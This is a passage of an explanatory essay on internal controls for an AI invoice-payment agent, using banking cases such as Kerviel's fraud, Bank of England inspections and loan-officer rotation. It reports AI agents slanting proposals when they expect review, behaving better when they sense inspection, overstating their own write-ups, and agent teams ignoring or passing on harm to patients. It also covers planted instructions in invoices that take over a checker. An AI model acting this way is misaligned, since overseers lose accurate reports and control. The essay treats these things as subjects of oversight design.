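A second person's approval can also change what the first person proposes. In *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms*, a University of St. Gallen study, Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015) examined 10,568 credit ratings that some 580 loan officers at six Swiss banks had proposed for small businesses between 2006 and 2013. The ratings ran from 1 (most likely to default) to 8. A formula supplied part of each rating, but the loan officer answered seven questions about the client's management and prospects, and could override the result by giving written reasons. About 77% of the ratings then needed a credit officer's approval. Unlike the credit officers, the loan officers were paid or promoted partly on how much they lent.

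Loan officers proposed higher ratings when someone else had to approve them, inflating roughly one in five by a notch. The credit officers expected this and lowered some ratings, but they reversed only about one in eight of those inflated by a notch. They were more likely to reverse an override than generous answers to the seven questions, and experienced loan officers relied more on the generous answers. Brown and colleagues conclude that the approval step did not make the final ratings more informative.

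Other differences between the banks could explain some of the gap, because three of them required approval for nearly every rating and two for almost none. At the one bank where many ratings needed approval and many did not, the effect was about half as large and statistically uncertain once the study allowed for loan officers' experience. The study found no sign that loan officers contributed less of their own judgement when they needed approval, although Aghion and Tirole's theory suggests they would.

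A firm can give its invoice agent the same 500 invoices twice to test whether it has learned to slant its proposals in this way. The firm tells the agent the first time that a person will review every payment, and the second time that the agent's decision is final. If the agent recommends paying more of the invoices when it expects a review, the reviewer is receiving slanted proposals.

### Checkers that make the same mistakes

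Suppose the manufacturer has two AI agents check each of its 1,000 large invoices, and each agent misses 20% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss 4% (20% of 20%). Errors on large invoices would cost the firm $77,500 a month with no review, so with both agents checking it would lose 4% of that, or $3,100 a month.

Now suppose that 15% of all errors are invisible to both checkers, perhaps because a forged delivery note looks perfect to any model. Each still misses 20% overall, so it misses 5 of the other 85 in every 100 errors, or 5.9% of them. If those misses are unrelated, the share of errors that both miss is

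s + (m − s)²/(1 − s)

where m is the share that each misses and s is the share invisible to both. With m at 0.20 and s at 0.15, the result is 15.3%, and the monthly loss is about $11,900.

| Checkers | Monthly loss if misses are unrelated | Monthly loss if 15% of errors are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $15,500 | $15,500 |
| 2 | $3,100 | $11,900 |
| 3 | $620 | $11,600 |
| 5 | $25 | $11,600 |

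Adding more similar checkers cannot bring the loss below about $11,600. The same arithmetic applies to people. A second human review of the large invoices would cost $6,000 a month and save $12,400 if the two reviewers' misses were unrelated, but only about $3,600 if they shared the 15% blind spot. The second reviewer is worth paying only if fewer than about 11% of errors are invisible to both.

A less accurate second checker can be the better choice if it tends to miss different errors from the first. Suppose it misses 40% of errors, independently of what the first checker misses. Together they miss 8%, and the firm loses $6,200 a month, little more than half of what it loses with two good checkers that tend to miss the same errors.

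Different language models share many mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten possible answers, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so a firm that buys the two best models on the market may get less independence than it hopes for.

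Later measurements support this. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

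Those 15 models included at least one with the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the others outvoted it. A firm with several checkers might therefore do better to hold a payment when any one of them objects than to count votes. This would raise more false alarms, since each extra checker will object to some good invoices.

None of these figures gives the manufacturer its value of s. Most measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, but the firm needs to know how often the second checker misses an error that the first one missed. Exam questions may also contain tempting wrong answers that invoices don't. The firm could measure the overlap by mixing 200 bad invoices, with their payment blocked, in with the real ones and counting how many get past both checkers. It should expect about eight if the checkers' misses are unrelated and about 31 if 15% of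 errors are invisible to both.

A model can answer the same question differently on different occasions, so testing it only once on each invoice may mislead. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) has each model answer every question five times. For any two models, it then compares all 25 pairs of answers to a question and counts those in which both make the same mistake. A firm could repeat its tests with planted invoices in the same way.

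Shared errors also distort a firm's estimate of how often its agent makes mistakes. Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others and found that a grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. This happened because the grader marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. If a model similar to the invoice agent grades the agent's work, the firm will probably underestimate the error rate, set its review threshold too high, and review too few payments.

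### Teams of AI agents

Two checkers can also fail because each leaves the problem to the other. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether teams of AI agents behave as safely as a single agent running on the same model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required catching at least 95% of cases and spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. These goals were incompatible, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

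In one arrangement, a single agent wrote the whole program. In the other, a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7, but five points or less with two weaker models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap by contrast, at three points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A firm can't predict how a team will behave from how the model behaves alone, or from how the team did on another job.

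Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to close the gap. They had agents approve each other's work, had separate agents or the manager review it, and told reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system. None of these reviews reliably helped, and neither did a group chat. Naming one agent as safety lead worked better, though unevenly across models. This agent was responsible for making the whole program safe and could change any part of it. The most reliable arrangement combined the safety lead with a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements before dividing up the work.

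The transcripts suggest why. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and when they found that it would harm patients, they were more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or pass it to someone else. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and have studied it in bystanders who see an emergency and wait for others to help. In the sepsis task, the single agent's advantage averaged 24 points across all five models, but shrank to four after accounting for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it.

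In the news task, those behaviours explained much less of the gap. All the agents were Claude models, and another Claude model classified their behaviour from the transcripts, so it may share their blind spots. The tasks also tested how agents chose between two goals, whereas most wrong payments are plain mistakes. But the finding that agents stick to their own part of the job is relevant to invoices. An agent that only checks amounts may notice a strange bank account and not report it, because bank accounts are another agent's job.

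A safety lead who can change anything would worry a bank's auditors, though, because Barings' auditors objected to a similar concentration of powers. In a programming exercise, the lead has to be able to repair the program. In a payments department, the lead can be allowed to look at every document and hold any payment, but not to prepare a payment, change its details or release it.

### Dividing the invoice agent's work

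The manufacturer can now divide a payment so that neither the agent nor any employee controls all of it.

| Step | Who does it | What they cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Add a supplier or change its bank details | Purchasing staff, after phoning a number already on file | Prepare or release payments |
| Prepare the payment | The invoice agent | Change orders, suppliers or limits |
| Match the invoice to the order and delivery note | Ordinary software with fixed rules | Change any of the documents |
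| Look for anything odd, and hold the payment if necessary | A second AI agent, named as lead | Prepare, change or release payments |
| Release payments above $1,500 | A human reviewer | Prepare payments |
| Compare the bank statement with the books | An accountant outside the payments department | Prepare or release payments |

The fixed rules are included because they fail differently from a language model. Software that compares an account number with the one on file cannot detect a forged delivery note, but text hidden in an invoice cannot make it treat two different numbers as a match.

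The second agent should read the original documents. Otherwise, as Rauba and colleagues point out, an AI agent that supervises others sees only their outputs. If the invoice agent leaves the new bank details out of its summary, a checker that reads only the summary can't check them. Reading the originals exposes the checker to planted instructions, which is another reason to let it do nothing more than put payments on hold. A planted instruction that takes over the checker can then delay a payment or keep the checker from objecting, but it can't send money.

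Separate logins for the two agents are not enough if one employee can rewrite the instructions of both. Like Leeson, who controlled both the trading and the back office, that employee would control both the work and the check on it. The firm can put different managers in charge of the two agents and apply dual control to the most sensitive changes, so that raising a limit or switching off a check takes two people from different departments. If both agents run on the same vendor's model, an update could also make them start missing the same errors at the same time. The firm can update one agent first and have both check the same invoices for a few weeks before updating the other.

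## Keeping records and inspecting the work

Dividing the work of making a payment among several people or AI agents protects a firm only while each of them keeps checking. If the manufacturer's reviewer starts signing everything unread, or its second AI agent stops objecting to anything, payments will go out exactly as before. Firms can use records, alerts and inspections to notice such lapses. A record shows what the agent did, if the agent cannot alter it. An alert notifies a person immediately when a payment or a running total looks wrong. In an inspection, someone who had no part in the work later compares some of it with the original documents.

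### The Bank of England inspects itself

In March 1783, the directors of the Bank of England chose three fellow directors, Samuel Bosanquet, Thomas Dea and Benjamin Winthrop, to inspect the whole business. The Bank had 321 permanent clerks that year (Murphy 2017, *Clock-Watching*). The committee, which proposed ready-made banknotes, spent a little over a year inspecting the clerks and wrote more than 80,000 words.

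The Bank of England's inspectors watched the clerks in each office at work, questioned the senior men, and then questioned junior clerks to check what the senior men had said. *Inspection and efficiency at the eighteenth-century Bank of England* (Murphy, 2015) shows how useful this check was. Mr Church, the head of the Bill Office, described its full working day to the inspectors, but one of his subordinates revealed that Church went home at about three. After that, the inspectors regularly interviewed more than one clerk in each office.

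The inspectors found few outright villains but a great deal of slackness. Clerks left valuable bills in open drawers during the day. Unpaid dividend warrants from the previous four or five years sat in a wooden cupboard to which every clerk in the office had a key. Senior men often left juniors in charge from half past three. A clerk named Charles Clutterbuck had recently forged notes worth £5,930, and the inspectors found that other clerks had a similar opportunity every day. Many clerks also dealt in government stock, against the Bank's rules. Two of those who confessed, Pearce and Pemberton, had already been reprimanded for it in the 1770s.

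The inspectors devoted one report entirely to the security of notes and bills. To shorten the queues for dividends, they recommended more staff, reorganised offices and restricted hours for transferring stock. The Bank's by-laws prohibited tips, but the inspectors thought the custom too well established to abolish. They proposed sharing the tips equally among the junior clerks and giving none to the heads of offices, whose salaries would rise to compensate. The heads would then have no reason to let their juniors press the public for tips.

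Murphy thinks the inquiry had a relatively limited impact, partly because the inspectors approved of much of what they saw. But the Bank kept inspecting, and by 1800 it had three permanent committees, one each for the stock offices, the printing and banknote offices, and the cash offices. It had also tightened its recruitment and management of staff.

An earlier historian, W. M. Acres, thought that counterfeit notes and frauds by staff had prompted the inquiry. Murphy argues that it was part of a wider campaign against waste and corruption in public finance during the American war. A government commission had been examining the public accounts since 1780. Two of its six members were directors of the Bank, and one, Richard Neave, was the Bank's governor when the inquiry began. The Bank's inspectors had powers similar to the commission's and, like the commission, went from office to office.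 The Bank's minutes don't record a reason for the inquiry, so Murphy's case is circumstantial. But it explains better than Acres's why the inspectors spent so much time on delays and working hours.

The clerks knew that the inspectors were coming. Within the fortnight before he or his staff gave evidence about how often the stored notes were checked, the chief cashier changed the checks from weekly to daily. Another clerk revived the lapsed practice of countersigning daybooks after hearing that the committee had suggested it elsewhere. The prospect of inspection improved the work, but it also meant that the inspectors did not see an ordinary week. They also missed some things or left them to others. Another committee's minutes record that eight clerks were absent for more than two months in one quarter of 1783, but the inspectors' findings do not mention it.

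The Bank of England's clerks worked in one place, but the Bank of Scotland had 20 offices by 1810. Scottish banks usually appointed a local merchant or lawyer to run a branch on commission alongside his own business. Electric Scotland's *Banking in Scotland* says that from 1801 the Bank of Scotland sent inspectors to check the cash, bills and vouchers at these branches. Other banks soon did the same, and the larger ones eventually set up inspection departments. The Medici had relied on accounts that Portinari drew up himself. A travelling inspector could have counted the money in his safe, but could not have learned from it whether a duke would repay a loan.

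### Seventy-four alerts at Société Générale

In January 2008, the French bank Société Générale discovered that one of its traders, Jérôme Kerviel, had bet €49 billion on stock market indices without permission. Closing the bets left it with a total loss of €4.9 billion. Kerviel's job was to make trades that largely offset each other. He made one-sided bets instead, entered false trades in the opposite direction to hide them, and cancelled the false trades before anyone asked the supposed counterparty to confirm them. The bank's inspectors later found 947 such entries.

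They also went back through the emails for signs that the bank had missed. Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008) lists 74 alerts about Kerviel's trades between June 2006 and January 2008. The inspectors linked 39 of them directly to the fraud and 25 indirectly, and found no established link for ten. (The trade press report *Kerviel acted alone, SG report finds* gives 93, from an interim version.)

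| Who raised or received the alerts | Number | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Market risk staff | 25 | Blamed recurring problems with recording trades, notified Kerviel and his superiors, and made sure the figure returned to normal |
| Middle office, checking trade entries | 16 | Followed procedure but did not verify Kerviel's answers |
| Staff comparing trading results with the accounts | 13 | Accepted his explanations and corrections, even improbable ones |
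| Accountants reviewing balances and dealings within the group | 12 | Accepted that the books agreed, or that someone had entered the wrong counterparty |
| Back office, settling and reconciling trades | 4 | Closed the matter once the middle office had corrected or explained it |
| Staff watching exposure to counterparties | 2 | Passed the alert to a support team, which did not try to understand Kerviel's explanation |
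| Staff checking brokers' fees | 1 | Confirmed that the fees matched the invoices |
| Staff calculating regulatory capital | 1 | Questioned Kerviel by email and in a meeting, which led to the discovery of the fraud |

Nearly everyone on this list did what the procedures required. Their task was to clear discrepancies, and Kerviel helped them by admitting a mistake and cancelling or changing the trade. Seven times he supported his story with a forged email. He also varied his false trades so that he rarely had to explain himself to the same people. Staff did not usually tell their superiors, because the procedures did not require it. When two managers heard in April and May 2007 that his explanations made no sense, they did nothing. Kerviel's desk also had no manager for eleven weeks that year, and he approved one month's earnings on his main portfolio himself.

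The Commission bancaire, which supervised French banks, reprimanded Société Générale and fined it €4 million. In its decision, published in the *Bulletin officiel du CECEI et de la Commission bancaire* (2008), it criticised the bank for having no way to notice that many anomalies came from the same trader. The control teams were busy processing trades, and each covered a type of product, so none saw everything on one desk. The bank's internal inspectors had already pointed out weaknesses in how it confirmed, changed and cancelled trades, but the bank was late to fix them.

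The regulator also noted that in 2006, after automating a monthly check of certain accounting adjustments, the bank dropped the daily check. This let Kerviel hide profits by posting false adjustments between the monthly checks.

The bank's inspectors concluded that Kerviel's superiors did not know about the fraud. Kerviel has always insisted that they did, as Mediapart reports, and they have denied it. The inspectors suspected a trading assistant who had entered almost 15% of the false trades, but could not question him because of the criminal investigation. If Kerviel's claim or the inspectors' suspicion is correct, some of the alerts failed because of collusion rather than inattention.

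After discovering Kerviel's fraud, the bank looked for others, partly by checking whether warning signs were concentrated on particular people. It investigated 315 employees and found nobody else using his methods. The same check at the end of July 2007 would have turned up more than 40 alerts about Kerviel.

A firm can send every alert about its invoice agent to a separate queue and count the alerts by supplier, type of invoice and version of the agent. Closing an alert should require evidence from outside the payments system, such as a phone call to the supplier, and the agent should not be able to close one itself. An agent that can cancel and re-enter a payment will make a discrepancy disappear as quickly as Kerviel did, even without intending to hide anything.

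When errors are rare, even a good alert system produces mostly false alarms. Suppose the manufacturer sets an alert that flags 90% of wrong payments and 2% of correct ones. Of the 9,000 small invoices each month, 45 are wrong, so the alert flags about 40 of those and about 180 correct ones. At $6 each, investigating all 220 costs about $1,300. An investigator who catches 80% of the real errors saves about $16,000, so the alert is well worth having. But an investigator who dismissed every alert as a false alarm would be right more than four times out of five and would finish the queue much faster.

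### Records the agent cannot alter

Traders on Kerviel's desk could create, change and delete trades in the bank's system. The bank had a project to stop traders from entering their own trades, but it was not due to reach his desk until 2008. The bank had still kept enough records for the inspectors to reconstruct the false trades afterwards, but before January 2008 none of its controls covered cancelled or modified trades.

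For the invoice agent, the payment system should write the record, and the agent's login should not be able to change or delete entries. A correction then appears as a new entry, with the mistake still visible above it. To reveal tampering, the system can also add to each entry a short code calculated from the previous entry. If someone alters an old entry, the code calculated from it will no longer match the one stored in the next entry. The person could recalculate all the later codes, so a department with no access to the payment system should regularly save a copy of the latest code.

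GOLDAi's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to international regulators in July 2026, proposes what to record before an AI agent takes an important action: who requested it, under what delegated authority, which facts and which version of the rules applied, and what the firm decided. GOLDAi sells this kind of software, so it has an interest in the answer, but the list is sensible. If a supplier disputed a payment after a change of bank details, the firm would need the invoice as the agent received it, the account number then on file, the limit in force and the name of anyone who released the payment. The firm should also record which version of the model was running.

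The agent's own account is a poor substitute for inspecting its work, as the overstated write-ups in Epoch AI's test showed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that developers build agents to control how they show their work, and that human oversight means little unless the person can check what happened without relying on the agent. It adds that even a simple question, such as why an agent changed its plan, can be impossible to answer in practice.

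An invoice agent's notes may well tell an inspector where to look, and none of this shows that they are usually false. But if the agent writes "checked against delivery note", the inspector should compare that with the system's record of which files the agent opened. If the agent never opened the delivery note, the statement is false. If it did, the inspector still has to compare the invoice with the delivery note, because the agent may have opened the note without checking the invoice against it.

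### Whom inspection deters

Inspection can earn its cost by making people behave better in case someone inspects them, or by finding faults that the firm can then correct. Economists have a simple formula for the deterrent effect. Suppose a clerk gains G by cheating if nobody looks and loses F if an inspector catches him. If the chance of inspection is p, cheating brings him on average

(1 − p)·G − p·F

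The clerk can expect to lose money by cheating once p is greater than G/(G + F). If the gain is $10,000 and the loss is $40,000, the firm has to inspect more than 20% of the clerk's work. If inspectors recognize only 80% of the frauds they look at, it has to inspect more than 25%.

A heavier penalty allows fewer inspections. Francis Fonton, a Bank of England clerk who embezzled money, was hanged. Murphy (2023), in *In search of virtuous bankers*, suggests that his punishment probably did more than the Bank's management to keep other clerks honest. If the penalty is only a reprimand, F is close to zero and the firm has to inspect nearly everything, which may be why Pearce and Pemberton were still dealing in stock years after they were reprimanded. The formula also assumes that people weigh the risks, and many thieves presumably don't.

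An AI agent has neither a G nor an F, so the formula does not apply to it. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of financial regulators internationally, dropped a similar comparison with staff in October 2026. The board's final guidance omits an earlier recommendation to treat AI as "synthetic employees" and warns instead that AI agents do not reason as people do.

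A model might still have learned in training to take more care when it sees signs of a check. A firm can't rely on that, and it would make inspection less informative because inspectors would see the agent's best work rather than its usual work. Inspectors should therefore choose which payments to inspect after the agent has made them, and leave no sign of the choice where the agent can read it.

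Deterrence does work on the people around the agent. Suppose a supplier can gain $1,400 from a false bill but would lose $12,600 in future profits if the firm caught it and stopped buying. Inspecting more than 10% of such bills would make cheating unprofitable on average. The same applies to an employee who could change the agent's instructions for a friend's benefit.

### How many payments to inspect

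Since inspection does not frighten the agent, it has to pay for itself by finding faults. If a share r of payments has a fault and an inspector takes n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one faulty payment is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

This assumes that the inspector recognizes a fault when looking at it. The table uses the usual $6 for each payment inspected.

| Payments inspected | Cost | Fault in 2% of payments | Fault in 0.5% | Fault in 0.05% |
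|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $300 | 64% | 22% | 2% |
| 200 | $1,200 | 98% | 63% | 10% |
| 600 | $3,600 | more than 99% | 95% | 26% |

If the inspector recognizes only 80% of the faults, the chance that 600 inspections will find a fault that affects 0.5% of payments falls from 95% to 91%. As a rule of thumb, the number of inspections needed for a 95% chance of finding a fault is about three divided by the fault's frequency, so a fault in one payment in 2,000 takes about 6,000 inspections.

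Deterrence depends on the share of payments inspected, so the number of inspections has to grow with volume. If a firm has to inspect 20% of payments to deter a clerk, it needs 2,000 inspections for 10,000 payments and 20,000 for 100,000. Detection depends almost entirely on the number inspected, so a firm looking for a fault in an AI agent needs about 600 inspections at either volume. AI agents also tend to repeat their mistakes. If an invoice agent misreads the account number on every invoice with an unusual layout, and those invoices are 2% of the total, 200 random inspections will almost certainly include one. The firm can then correct all of them at once, whereas a firm that catches one careless clerk learns little about the others.

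A single error does not show that something has changed, because the agent always makes some. The manufacturer expects one wrong payment in a monthly sample of 200 at the usual error rate of 0.5%. It could investigate whenever a sample contains four or more. If nothing has changed, it will investigate needlessly in about 2% of months. If an update has raised the error rate to 2%, the first month's sample will trigger an investigation 57% of the time.

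In this example the firm never recovers a wrong payment, so inspection can save money only by preventing later ones. Suppose that each month the firm spends $1,200 inspecting 200 of the 9,000 small invoices it pays without prior review. A rise in their error rate from 0.5% to 2% would cost an extra $67,500 a month. Inspection is worth paying for if it ends such a problem one month sooner at least once every 56 months. Vendors update their models far more often than that, although most updates presumably don't quadruple the error rate.

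Random inspection is poor at catching a supplier who sends two false bills a month, each just under the threshold. A sample of 200 of the 9,000 small payments has about a 4% chance of including either one. An inspector who sorts a year's payments by supplier could find the pattern in an afternoon. The firm should use both methods, because sorting finds only the kinds of trouble someone has thought to look for.

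### How much people can review

At ten minutes each, the manufacturer's 1,000 large invoices, 220 alerts and 200 inspections take about 237 hours a month, or nearly one and a half full-time jobs. The inspector also has to be someone other than the reviewer, because part of the inspector's job is to find the reviewer's mistakes.

Asking one person to work faster is a poor solution. Users of AI agents have to approve so many requests that they stop paying attention, which researchers call approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity have told US standards officials that this is a core weakness of approving each action. It also cites work by Google DeepMind, which expects attackers to exploit this fatigue by wearing reviewers down with requests or showing them harmless-looking summaries.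 Companies that sell AI agents benefit from fewer interruptions, but here they are admitting a weakness in their own products.

Most firms still supervise their agents closely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a survey by Pan and colleagues of 86 AI agent systems in use. In 68% of them, the agent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and about three-quarters relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. A person may be able to review ten steps, but an agent that pays 10,000 invoices a month takes at least tens of thousands of steps.

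People can miss faults even when they are paying attention. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also describes a controlled study in which 36 people supervised an AI agent writing software. They were confident in the result but missed defects that produced no error message, because they ran generic tests instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault. A reviewer who confirms that an invoice has a date, a total and an order number is making a similarly generic check, and the firm would learn more if the reviewer phoned the supplier about a new account number.

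Agents that are about equally accurate can also need different amounts of review. In another comparison, two systems had accuracy within 0.3 percentage points of each other when working alone. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A firm that chose between them on accuracy could pay for about a third more review.

The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that the Board's draft guidance of June 2026 took account of how little human review can achieve at scale. The final version calls for clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person. The manufacturer's $1,500 threshold is one such trigger.

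*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tracking each reviewer's workload against a set capacity and giving reviewers tools to search and group the logs, so that they don't have to read everything. It also suggests reserving some decisions for people, so that they keep the skill needed to judge the agent's work. An AI system can search and group the logs, but if it is similar to the agent it may overlook the same errors, so the inspector should still read some original documents chosen at random.

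The firm can plant bad invoices to measure how much its human reviewers can handle, as it might to test its AI checkers. If a reviewer catches 40 out of 50, the true rate is probably between 67% and 89%, which is roughly consistent with the 80% assumed here. If the reviewer catches only 25 after the workload doubles, the firm should hire someone or raise the threshold. Telling reviewers that the queue contains test invoices, but not which ones, should also make them read more carefully, since people dislike being caught missing errors.

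## Rotation and compulsory leave

Besides sending an inspector to check some of a person's work, a bank can give the whole job to someone else, either permanently (rotation) or for a couple of weeks (compulsory leave). The replacement deals with the same customers and open loans, and is likely to discover anything the predecessor left out of the reports. Rotation made loan officers at a bank in Argentina more honest, but at a bank in India it seems to have made them more careless.

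### Why the incumbent reports first

A loan officer who recommended a loan has a reason to keep quiet when the borrower gets into trouble. A successor, who didn't recommend the loan, would look good for spotting the problem. So an officer who will soon hand over the loan risks exposure by keeping quiet, and may do better to report the trouble first.

Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2010), in *Information and incentives inside the firm*, tested this idea at a large multinational bank in Argentina. Their April 2008 draft models an officer's choice between reporting and hiding bad news. In the model, good officers make better loans and also notice more of the loans that are going wrong. Reporting a bad loan is therefore evidence that an officer lends poorly but monitors loans well. Officers hide bad news when the evidence of poor lending outweighs the evidence of good monitoring.

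To see how a successor changes the choice, consider a hypothetical bank where half the officers are good and half are poor. Good officers' loans turn out well 80% of the time, and poor officers' loans 20% of the time. Good officers notice 75% of the bad loans, and poor officers notice 25%. The bank expects officers to report what they notice, so when an officer reports nothing, it assumes the officer noticed nothing.

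| What the officer does about a bad loan | Chance, in the bank's eyes, that the officer is good |
|---|---|
| Reports it | 43% |
| Keeps quiet, and there is no successor | 52% |
| Keeps quiet, and a successor reports it | 8% |
| Keeps quiet, and a successor misses it | 62% |

Without a successor, keeping quiet is better for the officer's reputation than reporting. If a successor has an even chance of spotting the trouble, keeping quiet leaves that reputation at 35% on average, so reporting is better. The officer still has reason to wait until the handover is close, because the borrower might recover before anyone else looks.

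### A three-year rule in Argentina

The bank recommended that no officer manage the same borrower for more than three years. Once an officer had managed a borrower for 34 months, there was a 58% chance that the relationship would end within the next three months. Relationships started on different dates, so an officer could be about to hand over one borrower while having two years left with another. Hertzberg and colleagues could therefore separate the effect of an approaching handover from the effects of particular officers' habits and the state of the economy.

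Hertzberg and colleagues studied 100 loan officers and 1,248 small and medium-sized firms, using ratings from December 1997 to December 2001. Every month, officers rated each borrower from 1 (safest) to 5. They had to rate firms in default 4 or 5, so they used their judgement only in choosing between 1, 2 and 3. A worse rating might mean that the officer had become more candid or that the borrower had become weaker. To tell these apart, the researchers compared each rating with those that other banks gave the same firm in the same month, which Argentina's central bank collects in a public register. The typical borrower dealt with seven banks.

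The figures here come from the 2008 draft, but the published article reaches the same main conclusions. At the end of the first year of a relationship, a borrower rated 2 was 20 percentage points more likely to default within 12 months than one rated 1, after allowing for other banks' ratings. By the end of the second year the difference had disappeared, so an officer's choice between 1 and 2 gave the bank no information it couldn't get from its competitors. At the end of the third year, when a handover was imminent, the difference was 28 points. The average rating also became more optimistic during the first two years, then worsened in the third as officers downgraded weak borrowers.

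The bank also had a computer calculate a second rating for each firm from financial statements, repayment history and collateral. Officers had no discretion over it. If borrowers had become easier to judge in the third year, or if officers had started collecting better accounts, the computer's rating should have become more accurate too, but it did not. The officers had apparently been gathering the facts all along and leaving the bad news out of their own ratings.

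Officers who kept their borrowers after three years had become as candid beforehand as those who moved, so the threat of a successor was enough to make them candid. The bank also used the better information. Its lending responded more to the ratings as a handover approached, and rose by about 41% relative to other banks' lending to the same firms, presumably because it could now tell which borrowers were sound.

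Hertzberg and colleagues then followed the officers' careers, measured by how many borrowers the bank later gave them to manage. An officer who downgraded a firm in the third year went on to manage about 15% fewer firms. If the successor made the downgrade instead, the previous officer's loss was two to five times as large, depending on the estimate. New officers who reported bad news in their first six months suffered no measurable harm. Officers in the oldest quarter, those over 38, did not change their ratings as a handover approached. Bad news also did less damage to their careers, perhaps because the bank had already formed its opinion of them.

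Later work supports the idea that bankers have reason to fear bad news. Gao, Kleiner and Pacelli's *Credit and Punishment* (2020) found that corporate bankers were more likely to leave their jobs after their borrowers were downgraded, defaulted or went bankrupt.

Under the three-year rule, the bank's ratings were still unreliable for much of each relationship. Hertzberg and colleagues can't say whether a two-year rule would have been better, because they had only one rule to study and the bank would have lost more of its officers' knowledge of their borrowers with more frequent moves. They suggest moving officers at random instead, because even those who stayed would know they might lose a borrower in any month, and so couldn't safely wait until the third year to report honestly.

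### Crop loans in India

In *Costs of Job Rotation*, Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2021) found that rotation can hurt performance when information is soft. They studied 43,771 crop loans, with a median size of about $450, from 14 rural branches of a partly state-owned Indian bank between 2005 and 2012. This bank also moved its loan officers after about three years. Most of the borrowers were farmers with no accounts, tax returns or credit history outside the bank. The branch manager met each borrower in person and decided on the loan alone.

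Each loan was due in a single payment after a year, so a manager who expected to leave after three years knew that a successor would have to collect any loan made in the third year. Compared with earlier loans, the default rate was 10 percentage points higher for loans made in the last six months of a manager's expected term, 18 points higher for the last three months, and 22 points higher for the final month. Defaults were common across the bank, with borrowers missing the due date on 63% of all loans, though many paid later.

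The successors might have caused the extra defaults, since they did not know the farmers and may have been worse at collecting. Bhowal and colleagues checked this with loans that managers had expected to leave to a successor but ended up collecting themselves because administrative delays kept them in place. The default rate on these loans was still about 15 percentage points higher than on loans the managers had always expected to collect, which suggests that the managers had chosen those borrowers less carefully.

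This also hurt farmers. When a loan passed from one manager to another, the new manager took more than a month longer to grant that borrower another loan. The new managers were probably right to suspect their predecessors' late loans, but some reliable farmers must also have had to wait.

The two studies are consistent if the effect of rotation depends on what a successor can find out. In Argentina, a new officer could open the borrower's file, see falling sales or missed interest payments, and show them to a superior. In India, no file recorded whether the previous manager had asked the neighbours about a farmer's debts. When a loan went bad, the bank could not tell whether one manager had chosen badly or the next had failed to collect, so neither had much to fear from neglecting their part of the work.

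The Indian managers behaved more like the Argentine officers when their decisions left a record. Near the end of their terms, they became less likely to lend to farmers who had defaulted before, and such loans would have shown up in the bank's own books. Corporate lending in Argentina and crop lending in India differ in many other ways, including how easily a bank can seize collateral. But this result compares loans within the Indian bank, so differences between the countries can't easily explain everything.

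Firms can also lose knowledge when they replace people. Norden, Van Doornik and Wang (2025), in *Labor Turnover, Information Production, and Bank Risk*, found that high staff turnover makes banks worse at producing information and increases their risk, especially when experienced staff or loan officers leave.

### Two weeks away

Bank supervisors in the United States ask for a much shorter replacement. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996) tells banks to keep employees in sensitive posts away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks, on the grounds that most frauds and embezzlements require the culprit's constant presence. Bank examiners at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation follow a similar policy. Their manual, quoted in BankersOnline's *What Is Required for Vacations by the FDIC?*, says that an embezzler has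 to keep altering records and answering questions from customers and colleagues.

Suppose a clerk pockets a customer's $500 deposit. To hide the gap, the clerk credits that customer with the next customer's deposit, then covers the second gap with a third deposit, and so on every day. If a colleague takes over for two weeks and credits each deposit to the right account, one customer will be $500 short and will probably complain.

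The rule covers sensitive posts, including trading and wire transfers. According to the Federal Reserve, the absent employee must not do any of the work electronically, another employee must process it each day, and the absence must last long enough for all pending transactions to clear. If the work piles up until the employee returns, the bank learns nothing from the absence.

The rule is supervisory guidance. The Federal Reserve told BankersOnline, for its *Why Two Weeks?*, that no law or Federal Reserve regulation covers vacations.

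The effect of compulsory leave is hard to measure, because a bank cannot count the frauds it never finds or the thefts the rule may deter. The case for it rests mainly on how frauds operate. Kerviel, for example, had to keep cancelling his false trades before anyone asked for confirmation. The Argentine study offers some indirect support, but it measured honest reporting before a permanent handover, not theft before a fortnight's leave.

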